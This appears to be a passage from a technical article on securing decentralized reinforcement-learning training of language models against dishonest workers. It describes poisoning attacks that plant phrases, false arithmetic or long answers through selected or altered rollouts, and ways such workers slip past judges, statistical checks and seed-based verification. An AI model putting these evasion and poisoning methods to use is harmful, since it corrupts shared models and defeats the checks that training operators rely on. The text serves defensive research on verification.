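| 32 | 790 s | 108 s | 14% | 270 s |
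| 64 | 365 s | 70 s | 19% | 133 s |
| 128 | 356 s | 54 s | 15% | 114 s |

Recomputation took 14 to 19% of the time for the whole step, and 40 to 53% as long as the model update. The second comparison matters more when untrusted machines do the sampling, because recomputation adds to the trusted machines' work. These runs still had the old weights loaded, so the figures exclude the time needed to store and load checkpoints.

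In the A-3PO experiments, recomputing $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ with newer weights took between 4 and 8 seconds per step. Skipping it reduced total training time by 16% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model (from 1.82 to 1.53 hours) and by 10% for the 8-billion-parameter model (from 16.10 to 14.54 hours). The paper's headline speedup of 1.8 times is relative to synchronous training, not to asynchronous training with recomputation.

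In a run like INTELLECT-2, recomputing the log-probabilities in one pass over the training data would take about 5 or 6% of the total computation. Computing log-probabilities for a text takes roughly a quarter to a third as much computation as training on it, because training also has to compute gradients. Generating INTELLECT-2's rollouts took about 4.5 times as much computation as training.

Auditing a sample takes less time. If recomputing everything takes 108 seconds, scoring a random 5% of the rollouts on the same hardware takes about 5 seconds. But the trainer then uses unchecked reported values for the other 95%. Recomputing everything keeps all forged values out of training and removes the need to choose how large a discrepancy to tolerate.

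A network with untrusted workers needs auditing anyway, to check that the text came from the right model. The validator could send the log-probabilities from that check to the trainer. If validators checked every rollout, the same pass would audit the rollout and recompute its log-probabilities with the old weights. If they can check only a sample, the trainer can recompute the rest with newer weights. With one update per batch, this requires no extra pass, because the trainer computes the same log-probabilities during the update and every ratio is 1. The unchecked rollouts would lose their correction for the age of the weights that generated them, but the update would not use any log-probabilities reported by workers.

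## What can a dishonest worker still do once the log-probabilities are right?

A dishonest worker can still choose which text to submit. Recomputing the log-probabilities shows how likely the behavior policy was to produce a response, but not whether the worker sampled the response from that policy. The worker can write a response some other way, or sample many responses from the policy and submit only the ones it prefers, and every log-probability will still be correct. Training then gives too much weight to whatever the worker favors. In experiments on small models, malicious participants who supplied a quarter of the responses planted content in the other participants' models this way.

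A network could remove most of this freedom by assigning the random numbers that workers use for sampling and checking that they used them. A worker could still withhold some of what it generates.

### The right probability under the wrong policy

Let $q$ be the distribution that the submitted text really comes from, and $\mu$ the behavior policy that the trainer assumes. The correct importance ratio is $\pi/q$, but the trainer doesn't know $q$, so it divides by $\mu$. The expected update is then

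$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\Big] = \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{q(y)}{\mu(y)}\,A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\Big].$$

This is the ordinary policy gradient with each advantage multiplied by $q/\mu$, just as a forged log-probability multiplies it by the forging factor. The derivation holds when the advantages are treated as fixed and $\mu$ gives nonzero probability to everything the worker submits.

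Suppose the current policy is the same as the behavior policy. It writes in a certain style 10% of the time, but half of a worker's submissions are in that style.

| | The style | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Share under the behavior policy | 10% | 90% |
| Share of the worker's submissions | 50% | 50% |
| Resulting weight, $q/\mu$ | 5 | 0.56 |
| Importance ratio the trainer computes | 1 | 1 |

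The number of responses gives the style five times its proper weight, and no clipping or masking rule takes effect because every ratio is exactly 1. To get the same weight from forged log-probabilities, the worker would need ratios of 5, which many of the limits described earlier would cap or reject.

Unlike forgery, this attack is bounded. No share in $q$ can exceed one, so a worker can't give a style more than $1/\mu$ times its proper weight, or 10 times in this example. Other workers dilute the effect further. If the worker supplies 5% of all rollouts, the style makes up 12% of the batch instead of 10%, or 14.5% if the worker submits only that style. The bound is looser for rare styles. If a style has a probability of 0.1%, a worker with 5% of the rollouts can submit only that style and raise its share of the batch to 5.1%, about 51 times the proper amount.

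The factor $q/\mu$ is never negative, so the worker still needs text that scores well. This requirement is weak when the checker tests only the final answer. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a correct answer also reinforces anything else the worker put in the response.

### Altered text alone can change a model

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen tested this in *Hail to the Thief*. Four participants, one of them malicious, each trained a copy of the same model and shared their responses. They exchanged only text, so the attacker had no log-probabilities to forge. The experiments used two 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, one for school mathematics and one for solving mathematics problems in Python. Each batch had 32 prompts with 12 responses per prompt, and the participants made one update per batch, so every importance ratio was 1.

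The attacker tried to teach the honest models four kinds of behavior. For the first three in the table, the result is the share of the honest models' responses that showed the behavior.

| Planted behavior | Result in honest models | Top-50 token check | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | Almost 100% after about 40 updates | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| A false piece of arithmetic | About 90% | Missed it | Models unlearned it after about 50 updates |
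| Use of an outside code library | Over 50% | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needlessly long answers | More than double the length | Missed it | Missed it |

Honest participants sampled only from the model's 50 most likely tokens at each position, and the top-50 check tests for this. A participant runs each incoming response through its own copy of the model and rejects it if any token falls outside that list. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that the false arithmetic passed because the wrong digit was among the 50 most likely tokens.

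The long answers passed for a different reason. The attacker generated many answers with the trained model itself and submitted the longest correct ones. The model had sampled every token, so only the selection made $q$ differ from $\mu$. Recomputing the log-probabilities exactly would not have exposed these answers either.

The judge, a separate 14-billion-parameter model, checked each response for errors and irrelevant content. In a separate test, it accepted under 4% of the responses with planted phrases or false arithmetic. It also rejected about a quarter of the correct solutions that came with the dataset, so using it would discard a lot of good training data.

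Withholding the answer key from workers didn't help in the two attacks tested without it. The attacker generated several solutions, took the most common answer as correct, and succeeded about as well as with the key.

The attacker's influence also depends on how the network forms groups. Suppose a fraction $x$ of a group's responses contain planted content and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. Each planted response has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-x)/x}$, so their combined effect is proportional to

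$$x\,\sqrt{\frac{1-x}{x}} = \sqrt{x(1-x)}.$$

This is 0.5 when half the group is malicious and still 0.4 when a fifth is. Attacks failed at very low malicious shares when groups mixed responses from several participants. But when one participant supplied whole groups, the false-arithmetic attack worked almost as well at lower participation, because the attacker also controlled the baseline. Spreading each prompt's responses over several workers is therefore a partial defense that adds little overhead.

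These results show that text alone is enough, but the attacks would probably take longer in a run like INTELLECT-2. The experiments used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, about 67 times INTELLECT-2's. The models also started out poor at the task, so a correct answer with planted content stood out from its group. Blagoev and colleagues calculate that the effect shrinks as the honest responses get better, and INTELLECT-2 started from a model that was already good at reasoning. Most of the attacks also took longer to work on 3-billion-parameter models. On the other hand, the attacker made no attempt to evade the defenses.

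A central trainer that owns its samplers doesn't have this problem. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls GRPO essentially robust to poisoned preference labels, because GRPO doesn't use preference labels, and cites Blagoev and colleagues for the case where untrusted machines generate the responses.

Templar Research learned from grail's early deployment that a valid hidden-state proof shows only that the correct model processed the text, since a miner can write or edit the text by other means and run the correct model over it afterwards. Such a miner could also have filled more of the training batch than its share of submissions by shaping its groups to rank well. grail's trainer received three to four times as many rollouts as it could use and kept the groups that ranked highest, based on reward per token and the spread of advantages within the group.

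### Why statistics alone are a weak check

A validator could look for submissions that are unlikely as a set. If a style should appear in 10 of 100 responses but appears in 50, chance is not a plausible explanation. This check only works if the validator knows which style to count.

General statistics are easier to apply, but a dishonest worker can also match them more easily. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues show this in *DiFR* for the average log-probability of the submitted tokens. They ran a model with weights compressed to 4 bits and adjusted the sampling temperature until the average matched the correct model's. A detector based on the average then did little better than chance.

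Comparing the submissions with fresh samples from the correct model is more thorough. But Karvonen and colleagues note that one such test needs about 100 reference responses per prompt, and a trainer that has enough compute to generate those would have little need for outside workers.

### Assigning the random numbers

A stronger check fixes the random numbers used for sampling. Sampling software starts from a number called a seed and computes a sequence that looks random, but the same seed always gives the same sequence. At each position, engines such as vLLM roughly add a number from this sequence to each token's log-probability and pick the token with the highest total. If the random numbers have the right distribution, this method picks each token with exactly its assigned probability.

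For example, say two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, or log-probabilities of −0.51 and −0.92. If the seed gives random numbers of 0.2 and 1.1, adding them to the log-probabilities gives −0.31 and 0.18. The software must pick the second token because its total is higher. A validator with the same weights and seed gets the same totals. If a worker submits the first token, the validator can tell that it didn't sample correctly, even though that token is more probable.

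The network has to assign the seed, because a worker that picks its own can try many seeds and submit the response it prefers. INTELLECT-2 assigned seeds to its workers but used them only to select prompts. Workers could still draw tokens however they liked, as long as they passed the statistical checks.

Each response also needs its own seed. If all the responses in a group had the same prompt, weights and seed, they would be identical and every advantage would be zero. Reusing a seed over time can also introduce a less obvious bias. *Break Step* (2026) studies models that are repeatedly fine-tuned on their own output. When every request in every round uses the same seed, the chance error in the samples becomes a fixed bias that each round of training reinforces.

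If the validator can reproduce the worker's computation exactly, a single altered token exposes the response. Blagoev and colleagues suggested this check as a perfect defense against altered text but did not build it. Exact reproduction is possible on matching hardware. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a test on two machines with H100 GPUs in which fingerprints of the prompts, model outputs and tokens matched in all 10,000 runs. Between an A100 and an H100, the outputs differed by about one part in ten million, so the paper proposes a separate pool of verifiers for each type of GPU.

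The validator would also have to perform operations in the same order as the worker, so it could not use its usual single pass over the finished text. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) proposes that the verifier regenerate a stretch of the response from the prompt and the preceding text, then compare it with the submission. This limits the extra work but leaves the rest of the response unchecked.

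Requiring exact results also slows the workers down. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites a slowdown of 58 to 98% for Verde, a system whose software gives the same results on different machines. Requiring one type of GPU would avoid some of that slowdown, but it would exclude many contributors and rule out the custom software that made grail's fastest miner so productive.

### Comparing tokens when the hardware differs

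Karvonen and colleagues designed their check, Token-DiFR, for machines that don't match exactly. The validator runs one pass over the submitted text, adds the random numbers from the assigned seed, and finds the token it would have picked at each position. The score for that position is

$$\delta = (\text{highest total}) - (\text{total of the submitted token}).$$

The score is zero when the tokens agree, which happened more than 98% of the time in honest runs. When tokens disagree in an honest run, it is normally because two totals are almost equal and a rounding error changes which is larger. If the totals were 0.184 and 0.183, for example, the score would be 0.001. In the earlier example, where the totals were 0.18 and −0.31, submitting the wrong token would give a score of about 0.5.

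The validator averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs. For two 8-billion-parameter models, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed, so one long reasoning response would expose a worker that ignored its assigned seed. Smaller deviations took more tokens to detect, usually 1,000 to 5,000 for an 8-bit format for the model's stored intermediate results.

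One test simulated something similar to a worker tampering with a few tokens. In 1% of positions, the sampler picked at random from the most likely tokens instead of following the model's probabilities. Token-DiFR detected this on an 8-billion-parameter model with a modest amount of text. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, where the baseline was honest runs on different types of GPU, the average score failed to detect random picks between the top two tokens, but scores that gave more weight to rare, large gaps succeeded.

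For training data, a validator should look for individual large gaps as well as a high average. If it only averages over 5,000 or 10,000 tokens, a worker could hide one altered response among many unaltered ones. A planted phrase would usually produce large gaps at its first few tokens, because the model would almost never have picked them.

A dishonest worker can still choose between tokens at near-ties, where either of two tokens would pass. If 1% of the positions in a 1,000-token response are near-ties, the worker has about ten such choices. Each choice can lead to a different continuation, so there could be around 1,000 acceptable responses to the same prompt and seed. The worker could generate some of them and submit the one it prefers. This is far less freedom than sampling without a seed, and the worker has to spend compute on every extra response.

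The check also depends on a known sampling procedure. Karvonen and colleagues did not test it on speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to accept or reject. A network that used the check would have to ban such techniques or adapt the check to them.

### Proofs that cover the sampling rule

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier check that a computation followed certain rules without repeating it. Song developed FlashProve-Next for companies that sell access to secret models. Each company publishes a commitment to its weights and sampling rule, so it can't change either later without detection. After answering a request, it proves that it holds a record of a computation that produced the answer under that rule. According to Song, the earlier FlashProve system handles only decoding that always picks the most likely token or uses a fixed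 seed.

By default, the guarantee only rules out responses in which at least half of the tokens break the sampling rule. Song states that a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. This tolerance makes sense for customers checking whether they got the model they paid for, because a cheaper model would affect nearly every token. But a planted phrase takes up only a small part of a response, so the default guarantee doesn't rule it out.

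Catching a worker that breaks the rule on a smaller fraction of tokens takes more checks. If a fraction $\rho$ of the tokens break the rule, the chance that $k$ random checks miss all of them is $(1-\rho)^k$. A cheater can rebuild the proof repeatedly until the checks miss, so Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts and requires an overall failure chance of at most $2^{-40}$. That takes 105 token checks at $\rho = 0.5$ and 691 at $\rho = 0.1$. By the same formula, $\rho = 0.01$ would take about 7,200, which is more tokens than many responses contain.

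The sampling rule also allows for some rounding, which gives a dishonest worker extra freedom. With 32-bit scores, this freedom is tiny. A token with a probability of 10%, in a group of tokens with a combined probability of 20%, could pass at most about 10.1% of the time. With 16-bit scores, that limit could rise to almost 20%.

For a 600-million-parameter model, building a proof with 153 checks took about 570 seconds, or 103 times as long as generating the response. Verifying it took about 11 seconds on an ordinary processor. To reduce the computation, Song suggests proving at most 1% of responses, chosen at random after the company has committed to all of them.

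Song also excludes a company that keeps changing its own contribution to the random numbers until it gets a response it likes. A training network would have to assign that contribution, as it would an ordinary seed.

These proofs are of little use to a network with a trusted validator. Much of their overhead comes from hiding the weights and prompts, which the validator of a training run already has. Song acknowledges that repeating the computation with the same seed works well for a verifier who has the weights, the full text and the seed. The proofs would be more useful if outsiders had to verify the rollouts without seeing the model.

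### Rollouts that never arrive

Even a perfect check of every submitted token can't show what the worker left out. Suppose a worker samples honestly from $\mu$ and submits response $y$ with probability $s(y)$. The submitted text then has the distribution

$$q(y) = \frac{\mu(y)\,s(y)}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[s]}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{q(y)}{\mu(y)} = \frac{s(y)}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[s]}.$$

To produce the fivefold weight in the earlier example, the worker submits every response in its favored style and one in nine of the others, which is 20% of what it generates. The largest possible weight equals the number of responses the worker generates for each one it submits, so a weight of 5 takes five times the normal computation. Forging a log-probability takes no extra computation, but an attacker with plenty of GPUs could still use selection.

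INTELLECT-2 used seeds to fix the prompts but not the token draws, so a worker could draw new responses to the same prompts as often as it wanted. Using the same seeds to fix the token draws would make this attack much harder. Within a step, a worker's seed changes only when it submits a file, so a worker that discarded its responses and tried again would get the same prompts and the same responses. It could only submit them or stop contributing until the next step.

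An attacker could get around this by registering several addresses. Each address has its own sequence of seeds, so the attacker could generate responses for all of them and submit only from those with favorable results. If registering an address is cheap, the attack again mainly requires more computation.

A network could instead derive the seed from the checkpoint, the prompt and the response's number in its group, leaving out the worker's address. If a worker failed to return a response, the network could give the same task to another worker, who would generate the same text unless a near-tie resolved differently. Withholding a response would then only cause a delay, provided the trainer waits for the replacement.

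Waiting conflicts with the purpose of asynchronous training. INTELLECT-2 typically rejected or discarded rollouts from outdated checkpoints, and longer responses take longer to generate. If a deadline excludes more long responses than short ones, the trainer receives too few long ones, and $q$ differs from $\mu$ even when every worker is honest.
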